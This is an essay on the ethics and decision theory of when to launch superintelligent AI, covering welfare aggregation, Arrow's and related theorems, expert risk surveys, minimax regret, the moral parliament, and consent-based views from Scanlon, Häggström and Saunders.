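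The effect also depends on how a judge measures who is worse off. Bostrom considers four ways of counting years of life:

| What makes a person better off | Who gets more weight | Effect on the best launch date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Having more years left | The old | Earlier |
| Having already lived more years | The young | Pushes it later |
| Having a longer life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
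| Reaching about 70, with little value in further years (the "full cup" view) | People who might die before 70 | Much later |

Bostrom uses an example to argue against counting only the years already lived. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He thinks it implausible that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim just for having lived fewer years so far. If we count total years, their claims are equal.

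Counting total years favours older people in rich countries, because medical progress should help today's children live longer than people now about 80. But the difference may be small. Suppose the old in the two-group example are 70 and the young are 20, so that without a launch both groups live to 80 and neither has priority. Taking square roots of total years instead of remaining years then lowers the acceptable risk from 43% to 36% ex ante and raises it from 24% to 29% ex post. This removes most of the disagreement between the two versions and returns the ex ante limit to that of a plain sum.

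On the full-cup view, the same two groups have no reason to launch if only the length of life matters. The old have already reached 70 and the young will reach it anyway, so success would add nothing of value, while failure would take 50 years from each young person. In the real world, some people would die before 70 without a launch, and a launch might also improve life, so some risk could be acceptable. Adler and colleagues discuss a stricter rule, sufficientarianism, under which no gain to people who already have enough can justify a loss to people who don't. If 70 years is enough, that rule would forbid the launch in this example however small the risk.

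Bostrom rejects the full-cup view because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. If superintelligence restored people's health and their friends were still alive, he sees no reason for extra years to stop being valuable at 70. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it covered only a single year, so it can't show how much they would value centuries.

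### Rich and poor attitudes to risk

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds a similar conflict between rich and poor. In his simplest model, AI makes everyone's consumption grow quickly, but each year of using it carries some risk of extinction. A person should want to continue as long as

v < g/δ,

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and v is the value of a year of her life divided by her yearly consumption. For an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, Jones values a year of life at roughly $250,000, so v is about 6. If AI produced growth of 10% a year, she should accept a yearly risk of up to 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

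Richer people have a higher v, because they lose a more comfortable life if they die and get less out of each percentage point of growth. How quickly v rises with consumption depends on the curvature, gamma. With a gamma of 1, someone who consumes a fiftieth as much as the average American has a v of about 2.1 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4.8%. With a gamma of 2, the differences are much larger. Someone who consumes half the American average should accept up to 4%, and someone who consumes twice the average only up to 0.8%.

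Jones concludes that people in the poorest countries, and people with low incomes in the United States, would be more willing to risk their lives for higher living standards. With a gamma of 2, however, his formula doesn't work for the very poor, because it implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. Almost any gamble would then look attractive, a result that reflects the formula more than how poor people value their lives. Jones's conclusion is more credible for moderate differences in income, or with a gamma close to 1.

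### Whether the gains reach the poor

A failed launch kills rich and poor alike, but the gains from a successful one could be very unequal. Jones's simple model assumes everyone's consumption grows at the same rate, and Bostrom's main models assume everyone gets the new medicine. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, and that people who take part in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the profits, but he leaves these questions out of his paper. Neither he nor Jones provides evidence on how the gains from AI are distributed, and their claims about the poor hold only if enough of the gains reach poor people.

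With a gamma of 1, a person who consumes a fiftieth of the American average should accept the same risk as the average American if her consumption grows by 3.5% a year while the American's grows by 10%. If hers grows more slowly than 3.5%, she should be more cautious than the American. If AI lowers her income, for example by replacing her work, growth gives her no reason to accept any risk.

A gamble on longer life can be worth taking even when access to the treatment is uncertain. In the two-group example, an old person with 10 years left gains from the launch if she has at least a 21% chance of getting the treatment after a success. Her individual prospects are therefore not very sensitive to unequal access.

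The total is more sensitive. Suppose some people in each group will certainly get no treatment, and everyone knows who they are. They face the 30% risk of death and gain nothing. The ex ante version then favours the launch only if more than about 61% of people get the treatment, and a plain sum of expected years requires more than 75%.

The people who miss out may also have the fewest years left, since Bostrom expects poor people to die sooner. If the treatment reached all of the young and none of the old, the launch would cut expected years from 10 to 7 for the old and from 60 to 56 for the young. The ex ante score would fall from 10.9 to 10.1, and priority for the worse off would count against the launch.

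## The case that no single function exists

The rules applied to the two-group example so far put the highest acceptable risk anywhere from zero to two thirds. Someone who believes in a single measure can say one of these rules is right and the rest are wrong. A sceptic thinks no function can combine people's conflicting values and beliefs without breaking some condition that any fair rule should meet. Arrhenius's theorem raised this problem for populations of different sizes, but the problem also arises when everyone concerned is alive today.

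### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three equally large groups vote on whether to launch now, wait, or never launch. The first is old and prefers launching now, then waiting, then never launching. The second is young and prefers waiting, then never launching, then launching now. The third wants a permanent ban but fears that waiting would leave the launch to a less careful country, so it prefers never launching, then launching now, then waiting. Two groups prefer launching now to waiting, two prefer waiting to never launching, and two prefer never launching to launching now, so whichever option the voters adopt, a majority would prefer another.

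Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have similar trouble. He considered any rule that takes everybody's ranking of three or more options and returns a complete and transitive ranking for society. He set four conditions:

- The rule works whatever rankings people have.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
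- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always become society's.

No rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting fails because it sometimes produces a cycle instead of a ranking. A rule that gives two points to each voter's first choice and one to her second always produces a ranking, but it breaks independence. Under that rule, whether launching now beats never launching may depend on where people rank waiting.

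Some economists respond by dropping the first condition. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting produces no cycles if the options lie along a line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from her favourite on either side. Launch dates lie along a line, and if every voter fitted this pattern, the median voter's favourite date would beat all the others. The third group doesn't fit, because it prefers both extremes to the middle. Anyone who thinks a pause is more dangerous than either launching now or a permanent ban ranks the options this way, so Black's result may not help with AI.

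### Comparing one person with another

Arrow's rule uses only people's rankings, so it must treat two launches the same way if the old favour both and the young oppose both. This holds even if one launch gives each old person 11 years and takes 4 from each young person, while the other gives each old person 1 year and takes 40 from each young person.

Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's result still holds if we know how strongly each person prefers one option to another but can't compare one person's utility with another's. He also showed that if we can make the comparisons that the minimum or the sum requires, either rule meets Arrow's conditions, restated for utilities. This moves the dispute from voting rules to whether anyone can make these comparisons.

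If we also require the rule to treat everyone alike, and make some technical assumptions, the only welfare functions left are the family that Berdoz and Wattenhofer use. This family runs from the minimum to the maximum, with the average and the product in between. The product requires only a shared zero, so if we set zero at immediate death, we can measure each person's welfare above it in a different unit without changing the ranking.

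The table applies these rules to years of life in the two-group example, scoring each outcome first and then averaging over success and failure.

| Welfare function | Comparison it needs | Highest acceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum | Who is worst off | 67% |
| Product | A shared zero | 50% |
| Average | Sizes of gains and losses | 36% |
| Maximum | Who is best off | 25% |

The product of people's utilities seems attractive because it needs little information, but it gives the same score to extinction and to an outcome in which one person dies immediately. Berdoz and Wattenhofer mostly require utilities above zero, which avoids the problem but doesn't settle what utility to assign to death.

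The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that comparisons between people's satisfactions are value judgements that no observation can test. Sen replied that we can often make rough comparisons even if exact ones are impossible. For example, we can judge that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. If we allow a range of exchange rates between one person's welfare and another's, one option is better than another when it produces more total welfare at every rate in the range.

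In the two-group example, the old gain 44 billion expected years and the young lose 16 billion. If everyone agrees that a young person's year is worth between one and two times as much as an old person's, the young lose the equivalent of at most 32 billion of the old's years, so launching is better at every rate in that range. If some people reasonably think a young person's year is worth three times as much, the loss could be equivalent to 48 billion, and the ranking doesn't determine whether launching is better. Rough comparisons can therefore settle some launch decisions, but a single function would need one exchange rate between young and old people's years.

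### Values without a common scale

A single person can face the same difficulty if two of their values are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. Suppose a successful launch gives everyone 20 more years of life but leaves humans with little say in how society runs. Someone who cares about both long life and self-government may be unable to say whether that future is better or worse than the present.

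She might conclude that the two futures are equally good. The philosopher Joseph Raz gave a test for this. If they were equal, a slight improvement to one, such as an extra day of life for everyone, would make it better than the other. If she still can't say which is better after the extra day is added, the two weren't equal, so her ranking is incomplete. John Broome has suggested that such comparisons are vague, in the way that it can be vague whether a man with little hair is bald. Ruth Chang thinks the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

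An incomplete ranking can still settle many choices. Economists represent one with a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and count an option as better only if it scores higher on every function. Suppose losing self-government after a successful launch is as bad as losing between 1 and 10 years of life per person, and our judge can't narrow the range. A success is then worth between 45 and 54 years on average, against 35 without a launch. Launching is better on every function if the catastrophe probability is below about 22%, and worse on every function if it is above about 35%. At the 30% in the example, launching is better on some functions and worse on others, so the ranking doesn't settle the choice.

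A developer can choose whether to launch without believing that its choice is the best option. Economists often object that choosing forces a ranking, because the developer treats whichever option it picks as at least as good as the other. But Sen pointed out that a donkey between two piles of hay that it can't compare should still eat one of them, because starving is worse than either.

The objection is stronger when someone makes many choices. If she can't rank the present against the longer life under AI, she might trade the present plus an extra day for the longer life, then trade the longer life for the present without the extra day. Neither trade seems to leave her worse off, but after both she has lost a day. She can avoid the loss by remembering what she gave up and refusing the second trade, but then she is choosing by a policy that covers both trades.

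Governments face a similar problem. A regulator that pays $20 million to save a life in one programme but refuses to pay $2 million in another could save more lives by moving money from the first to the second. That is a good argument for using one price for equal reductions in the risk of death. But the regulator can't use it to work out how many years of life human self-government is worth, because a regulator could be consistent with any exchange rate between the two. An organisation may have to adopt some exchange rate to be consistent, but that doesn't make the rate correct for everybody else.

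### When beliefs conflict

Even people who agree on how to compare welfare may disagree about what will happen. Suppose two rival developers are considering a race in which the winner will gain 10 units of welfare and the loser will lose 20. Each thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, so each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 and approves of the race, even though together they are certain to lose 10.

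If two parties approve of the AI race for incompatible reasons, a rule that respects unanimous approval would still endorse it. Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this problem because it assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities.

In 1979 the economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed that an obvious remedy conflicts with unanimity. The remedy is to combine people's beliefs into one set of probabilities, combine their values into one utility function, and then maximise expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser required the group to adopt any probabilities that all its members share and never to choose an option when all its members prefer the same alternative. They proved that if beliefs and values can vary freely, only a dictatorship meets these conditions.

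The conflict appears in the two-group example if the old and the young disagree about the risk. Suppose the old believe the probability of catastrophe is 60% and the young believe it is 20%. The old expect 0.4 × 30 = 12 years with a launch and 10 without one, and the young expect 0.8 × 80 = 64 years with a launch and 60 without one, so both groups want the launch. A planner who averages the two beliefs gets a 40% risk. At that risk, people can expect an average of 33 years with a launch and 35 without one, so she would block the launch even though both groups want it.

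In 1995 Mongin dropped the assumption that society combines beliefs and values separately. He required only that society's choices respect unanimous preferences and fit expected utility theory for some probabilities and utilities. If people's beliefs and values differ enough, society's ranking must again match one person's, and under a stronger unanimity condition no ranking meets the requirements. A judge who uses one utility function for humanity must therefore sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares, unless she adopts one person's view.

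The rivals' race suggests that overruling everyone can be sensible, and researchers have since tried to identify when. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed in 2004 that unanimity should bind society only where people agree on the probabilities. Society then uses a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and Schmeidler suggested another test in 2014, under which a unanimous choice counts if at least one shared belief would lead everyone to approve it. The race fails this test because each developer gains on average only if its chance of winning is above two thirds, and under any shared belief the two chances can't both be that high.

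These two repairs lead to opposite conclusions about the launch. If society gives the two beliefs equal weight, the first repair leads to the 40% estimate and blocks the launch. The launch passes the second repair's test, because both groups would gain if the risk were 20%. Anyone who wants a single function has to decide whether people's approval matters more than the best available estimate. A developer's estimate may also be biased towards launching.

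### How much experts disagree about catastrophe

Beliefs about AI differ far more than they do in this example. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports well-known researchers' estimates of p(doom), which range from 0% for Yann LeCun through about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton to almost 100% for Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

Prominent people may hold unusually extreme views, so larger surveys are a better guide. In a December 2024 survey published in September 2026, the research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article. A year earlier, the median was 5%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%,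 and 26% gave at least 25%.

Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts invited answered its survey, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because they publish less. The respondents also disagreed about policy. When asked what global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than the current pace, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace.

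Estimates from other surveys differ partly because the surveys cover different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a much lower threshold, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 risks a probability above 10% for the five years to 2030. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave an average probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe loss of power, but people who attend such events may be unusually worried.

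Differences in wording don't explain all the disagreement. For an earlier project, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the probability of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's 0.12%.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety. If that explains the disagreement, teaching people those ideas might reduce it. But many experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on a wide range of AI questions, each expert's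 own uncertainty contributed about as much to the total variation in forecasts as disagreement between experts did.

Someone can give catastrophe a high probability, such as 10%, and still worry more about misinformation. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers. Only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in answer to an open question, according to Portfolio.

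None of these surveys covered the probability that a particular launch would cause a catastrophe, which would depend on the system and its safeguards. But if experts' estimates for a launch varied as much as the survey estimates do, most of the limits in the two-group example would be above some estimates and below others.

### Choosing without agreed probabilities

A judge who doesn't trust any single estimate can try to choose without one. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg gave evidence that many people prefer bets whose odds they know. In one of his examples, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they think black is less likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests that they think black is more likely, so no single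 probability of drawing black fits both choices.

Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, sets out how a planner might choose in such cases. She lists the possible states of the world and the welfare that each action would produce in each state. She first discards any action that another action matches in every state and beats in at least one. To choose among the rest, she can use one of three rules:

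- **Expected welfare:** assign a probability to each state and choose the action with the highest average welfare.
- **Worst case, or maximin:** choose the action whose lowest possible welfare is highest.
- **Minimax regret:** for each action and state, find how far the action falls short of the best action in that state. This shortfall is the regret. Choose the action whose largest regret is smallest.

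The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the worst-case rule, and the statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951. The two rules can give opposite answers, but they are easy to confuse because both are based on extremes.

Suppose the evidence in the two-group example shows only that the probability of catastrophe is between 5% and 60%. The table gives average years of life per person.

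| Action | If the risk is 5% | If the risk is 60% | Worst case | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | 52.25 | 22 | 22 | 13 |
| No launch | 35 | 35 | 35 | 17.25 |

The launch fails the worst-case rule, because 22 is less than 35, but it passes under minimax regret. Launching when the risk is really 60% loses 13 years compared with not launching, which is less than the 17.25 years lost by not launching when the risk is really 5%.

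With only these two actions, minimax regret gives the same result as using the midpoint of the range, which is 32.5% here and below the 36% limit for a plain sum. A judge who turns to minimax regret because she distrusts a single estimate therefore still acts on one, set by the least and most worried experts. If the upper end of the range were 70% instead of 60%, the midpoint would be 37.5% and she would reject the launch. If the range ran from 0% to 99%, roughly the range of the well-known researchers' estimates, she would reject it by a wide margin. Manski says that the planner should list only states that are credible given plausible theory and the available data, but experts also disagree about which states are credible for AI.

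The answer also changes if we describe the states differently. Instead of listing possible risks, we could list two states, one in which the launch would succeed and another in which it would kill everyone. Launching in the second state has a regret of 35 years, while refusing in the first has a regret of 20, so minimax regret now rejects the launch. This version ignores all evidence about how likely failure is, which seems a serious fault when testing can provide it. The worst-case rule has the same fault when applied to these two states, and it gives the same verdict as Rawls's rule.

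The worst-case rule also depends on what could happen without a launch. If the judge thinks a pandemic or war could otherwise kill everyone at once, both actions have a worst case of zero years, and the rule can't choose between them.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the developer won't take can also reverse the ranking of two others, a problem that recalls Arrow's third condition. Suppose the developer can also redesign the system. If the risk is really 60%, the redesign fixes the fault and gives people 45 years on average. If the risk is really 5%, the redesign introduces new faults and gives them 15. The redesign's largest regret is more than 37 years, so a developer following the rule won't choose it. But its availability raises the regret of launching at 60% risk from 13 years to 23, which moves not launching above launching in the ranking.

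In some policy problems, a planner who follows minimax regret divides people between two actions. Manski gives the example of treating some patients aggressively and monitoring the rest, which limits the damage if one approach turns out to be wrong. In our example, his formula would launch the system for about 57% of humanity. But a developer can't diversify in this way when a failure kills everybody, including the people outside the 57%.

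Manski accepts that these rules can make a choice reasonable without making it optimal. He also wants society to choose the welfare function and researchers to describe the uncertainty. In the two-group example, even if everyone agrees on the welfare function and the uncertainty, two reasonable rules can still lead to opposite verdicts. A judge could criticise a developer for an action that no reasonable rule supports, but here she couldn't use these rules to fault it for either launching or refusing.

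### The moral parliament

Another approach is to reach a decision without agreeing on one function. Bostrom proposed in 2009 that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. The philosopher Toby Ord helped develop the idea.

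The parliament's main attraction is that the theories don't need a common unit. If someone instead puts the theories on one scale and averages them, weighted by their probabilities, the theory with the largest numbers can dominate. Suppose the two-group launch puts at risk four centuries of births, or about 475 life-years per living person, that would otherwise be safe. A judge who averages should then reject the launch even if she is 97.5% sure that only living people count and gives the total view the remaining 2.5%. In a parliament, the total view would have 2.5% of the delegates, who would need to persuade others.

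Simple majority voting would have the opposite fault, because delegates for one theory could ignore all the others if they held 51% of the seats. In Bostrom's proposal, the delegates therefore expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Since every vote changes those chances, large groups have a reason to offer compromises to small ones. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes.

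Suppose some delegates represent living people in the two-group example and others represent future generations. If the 30% risk again falls by a tenth each year, both sides gain from waiting ten years, by which time the risk is about 10%. After that they disagree, because the old would die without the new medicine while the risk to future generations would still be falling. The delegates for future generations might win a longer wait by supporting more medical research for the old, or by giving way on another issue that matters less to them.

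The parliament's votes could cycle, as in Arrow's problem, so the result may depend on the order in which the delegates vote. It may also depend on which issues they can trade. Delegates have little to offer one another if they decide only whether to launch, but much more if they also decide on timing, safety spending and the distribution of the gains. Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a formal version based on bargaining theory. They found it somewhat less likely than averaging to let an improbable theory with enormous stakes dictate the decision, but tentatively concluded that averaging was still better overall.

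Someone also has to allocate the seats. A person using the parliament to settle her own doubts can allocate them according to her confidence in each theory. But when a company uses it to decide for everybody, its staff's confidence has no special authority, and allocating seats by public opinion would require deciding whose opinions count. If the delegates represented real people with different beliefs about the risk, they could also make deals like the rivals' race, in which both sides expect to gain but their combined result is certain to be a loss.

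A developer could still use a moral parliament to look for plans that several moral theories can accept. An outsider would find it harder to judge the developer this way, because a vote selects an option without measuring how much worse the others are. If a developer launched after the parliament had voted to wait, the vote alone wouldn't show whether the mistake was slight or enormous.

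## Rights, consent and the standing to take risks for others

The delegates in a moral parliament are imaginary, and a developer that consults one is still deciding for eight billion real people. Many people would say that a private company had no right to go ahead with a launch, even if it raised humanity's expected welfare on a measure that everybody accepted. On this view, a favourable calculation gives a developer no authority over other people's lives, just as a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help a patient may not perform it if she refuses.

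The people most exposed to the danger have little control over it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable and assigned the most responsibility for reducing the risks to AI developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies.

### Rights against imposed risk

Most people believe in a right not to be killed, even when killing one person would save several others. If that right also covered every risk of being killed, it would forbid far too much, including driving, since every car journey slightly endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. Nozick, who thought that rights limit what anyone may do for the greater good, asked how small a probability of harm could still violate someone's rights, and he saw no principled way to draw the line.

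A society can still set a limit on the risk that people may impose on others, such as one chance in a million. That limit would allow driving but forbid launching a system with a 30% chance of killing everyone. The exact limit hardly matters for a 30% risk, but it would matter for a developer who claimed a risk of one in 100,000. A limit on each act also does not cap the total risk, because a developer can take many small risks one after another.

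The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Pedestrians, for example, put up with danger from other people's cars, and in return they can use cars, buses and ambulances themselves. It's hard to see a launch in the two-group example as this kind of exchange, because the old can expect to gain from it while the young lose, and neither group exposes the developer to a comparable risk in return.

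We could also interpret the right as a right not to be made worse off in expectation. The limit in the example is then 25%, the point at which the young stop gaining. But the surgeon's patient may refuse an operation that is good for her, so someone who takes consent seriously will also object to a launch below 25%.

### Comparing individual complaints

Contractualists avoid fixing a single probability by asking whether we could justify an action to each person it affects. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who developed the best-known version, held in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternative. We don't add up different people's complaints.

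Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, who is trapped under equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. With enough viewers, total welfare would be higher if he were left there until the match ended. Scanlon would rescue him at once, because no single viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's pain.

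In the two-group example, this refusal to add can permit a launch, even though it may seem to protect the young from one. If complaints rest on people's prospects, each young person can complain that she loses 4 expected years if the developer launches, and each old person can complain that he loses 11 if it doesn't. The old person's complaint is stronger, so the developer may launch.

The highest acceptable risk on this version is 36%, the same as for a plain sum, but only because the two groups are equally large. If the old were a tenth of humanity, the average person would lose 2.5 expected years from a launch at 30% risk, so a plain sum would rule it out. A contractualist who looks at prospects would still accept it, because no young person loses more than 4 years, however many young people there are.

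A young person can reply that her complaint is more serious in kind. If the launch failed, the developer would have killed her, whereas if it refused to launch, it would only have failed to help the old. Her complaint is stronger if a loss the developer inflicts counts more than 2.75 times as much as a benefit it withholds. Contractualists can accept a distinction between harming and not helping, but their theory doesn't supply the multiplier.

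They also disagree about whether complaints should rest on prospects at all. Johann Frick argues that they should in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), using a case about a million children who will die of a virus unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine is certain to save every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick would choose it, although about 1,000 children will probably die. If we compare how the children's lives turn out, a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, and we should choose the first vaccine.

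In his 1998 book, Scanlon refused to discount a person's complaint just because the harm was unlikely. He has since moved towards Frick's position. A third option is to compare outcomes but multiply each loss by its probability. In the two-group example, the three versions give these results:

| Basis of complaint | Strongest complaint against launching | Strongest complaint against refusing | Verdict at 30% risk | Highest acceptable risk |
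| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospects | A young person loses 4 expected years | An old person loses 11 expected years | Launch | 36% |
| Outcomes, ignoring probability | A young person loses 60 years | Anyone loses 20 years | Refuse | None |
| Outcomes, multiplied by probability | 0.3 × 60 = 18 years | 0.7 × 20 = 14 years | Refuse | 25% |

Ignoring probability again seems to rule out driving, since a pedestrian killed by a car loses decades of life, while a driver who stays at home loses only convenience. Scanlon's original answer was that people may do risky things if they take reasonable precautions, because a stricter principle would restrict everyone's life too much. That is plausible for cars and aeroplanes, but it's unclear what precautions would be reasonable for a launch that still had a 30% chance of killing everyone after the developer had taken them.

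The main difficulty with judging a risk by each person's prospects is that the verdict may depend on ignorance of who will be harmed. If doctors knew in advance which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail, each of them would have a decisive complaint against it. The difficulty is milder for a launch, because everyone shares the same fate and no hidden minority dies so that the survivors can gain.

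### Häggström on risking everything

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks the reader to imagine riding in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to decline. He compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the GPT-5 model.

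Häggström names three differences between the cases and thinks each gives Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model, the stakes are vastly greater with AI, and the driver at least asks his passengers.

The second difference is less one-sided than Häggström suggests. The benefits of advanced AI could also be much greater than five minutes saved. A utilitarian would refuse the jump too, so a better test of whether consent matters would be a taxi in which one passenger is having a heart attack and will probably die if the car waits. The passengers might then disagree, as the old and the young do about the launch, and a driver who jumped without asking them could not justify it by the expected number of survivors alone.

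If a release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. Häggström gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He wouldn't object to a probability of 10⁻³⁰, which is far smaller than the risk of dying while crossing a street.

Between these extremes, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has proposed that each person name a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. His own is 2%, partly because he hopes AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't state his, but he puts the current risk in double digits and considers that far too high. He also thinks that developers should have to show the risk is small before they release a system,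 and that their safety tests so far can't show this.

He warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If the risks are independent and each release carries a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. To keep the total risk near 2% over those releases, a developer could allow only about 0.06% for each. If one release goes well, people may learn that similar systems are safer than they feared, although a more capable successor could bring new dangers.

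Häggström's precedent is the Trinity test of July 1945, the first nuclear explosion. Some physicists had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They concluded that this was very unlikely, but the report Häggström quotes ends by calling further work "highly desirable". He sees a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, in which the company judged the model probably unable to copy itself and gather resources on its own, then called for more research. But the nuclear report is dated 1946, so it is imperfect evidence of how confident the physicists were before the test.

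### Saunders's burden of proof

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Trinity test. He says he could accept the test because calculations had shown beyond reasonable doubt that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. He would have opposed it if the evidence had been much weaker, and he thinks even a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending all life would probably have been too high.

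Saunders spent three years on OpenAI teams preparing for AI systems smarter than most humans. His argument starts from the fallibility of human judgment rather than from rights. He distrusts people who simply choose whatever they think will have the best consequences, because their picture of the world may be wrong and those around them may influence their judgment. There were plausible arguments based on consequences for joining the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and for using the bomb on Japan. He prefers rules that limit the damage if the person following them is mistaken.

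One of Saunders's eight principles is to seek as broad and legitimate an authority for a decision as circumstances allow. At a minimum, the decision should involve people with no money or power at stake. When a risk affects the whole world, he would ideally include people outside the United States and try to find out what the public thinks. Another principle is not to impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit. The developer has to examine costs and benefits with equal rigour and submit the case to independent reviewers. Benefits of 1.1 times the costs wouldn't be enough for him, but 10 times might be, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't off by a factor of ten.

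In the two-group example, a launch gives the average person a 70% chance of gaining 20 years of life and a 30% chance of losing 35. The expected gain is 14 years and the expected loss is 10.5, a ratio of about 1.3. To reach a tenfold margin, the developer would have to reduce the risk to about 5%. For the young alone, the limit would be about 3%.

Saunders also ranks kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof that the danger can't arise ranks highest, but he considers this impossible for AI. A theory good enough to estimate the risk precisely, as in nuclear physics, ranks second, followed by a safety argument that the scientific community broadly accepts, combined with testing. Arguments that outsiders have never examined rank near the bottom, followed by the general impression that a system seems fine. If a system had behaved dangerously and its developers had patched it without understanding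 the cause, he would not accept it, because it might have many similar faults.

If the best evidence available for AI is some way down this list, demanding overwhelming evidence may amount to a ban for now. Saunders would like a safety case showing that the risk is acceptably low regardless of the benefits, but he fears that nobody will understand the systems well enough to produce one. He therefore expects developers to weigh safety against benefits, including any benefits that reduce other risks.

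A tenfold margin could also stop careful developers while careless ones continue. Four of Saunders's principles deal with such races. A developer that says it must race should state when it would stop, check how close its rivals are, compare the harm of their winning with the danger of racing, and seriously try alternatives such as negotiation. The last two are to avoid giving power to people whom nobody can hold to account, and to notice when you can no longer live up to your own principles, in which case Saunders thinks the safest default is to leave.

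He resigned after concluding that OpenAI wasn't meeting such standards. By his account, the first draft of its safety framework left open whether the company would release a system it knew posed a "Critical" risk, the highest level. After he and others objected, OpenAI committed not to release such a system unless it could reduce the risk. But its chief executive still had the main say on whether a system was safe enough, and could overrule the internal safety advisers.

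### People who die while others wait

Defenders of a launch can answer that about 62 million people already die every year, and hardly any of them consented to that either. If superintelligence could have saved some of them, those people are victims of delay. An old person in the two-group example might accept that the developer owes the young an explanation for launching, but ask why nobody owes him one for refusing to launch.

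The usual reply is that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. A developer that doesn't launch leaves old people with the ten years they already had, while a failed launch takes those years away. Many consequentialists reject this distinction because old people lose just as much when someone withholds a treatment as when someone shortens their lives. Contractualists can accept the distinction and still take delay seriously, because they have to compare the old person's complaint with the young person's before they reject a launch.

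A government that bans a launch also makes a decision for other people. Some old people would gladly take the risk, and the ban stops them without their consent. If any one person could veto either a launch or a ban, the government could neither allow the launch nor ban it. Anyone who relies on a veto therefore has to say what may happen when people disagree. The natural answer, that developers should leave others alone, already assumes that imposing a risk is worse than withholding a benefit.

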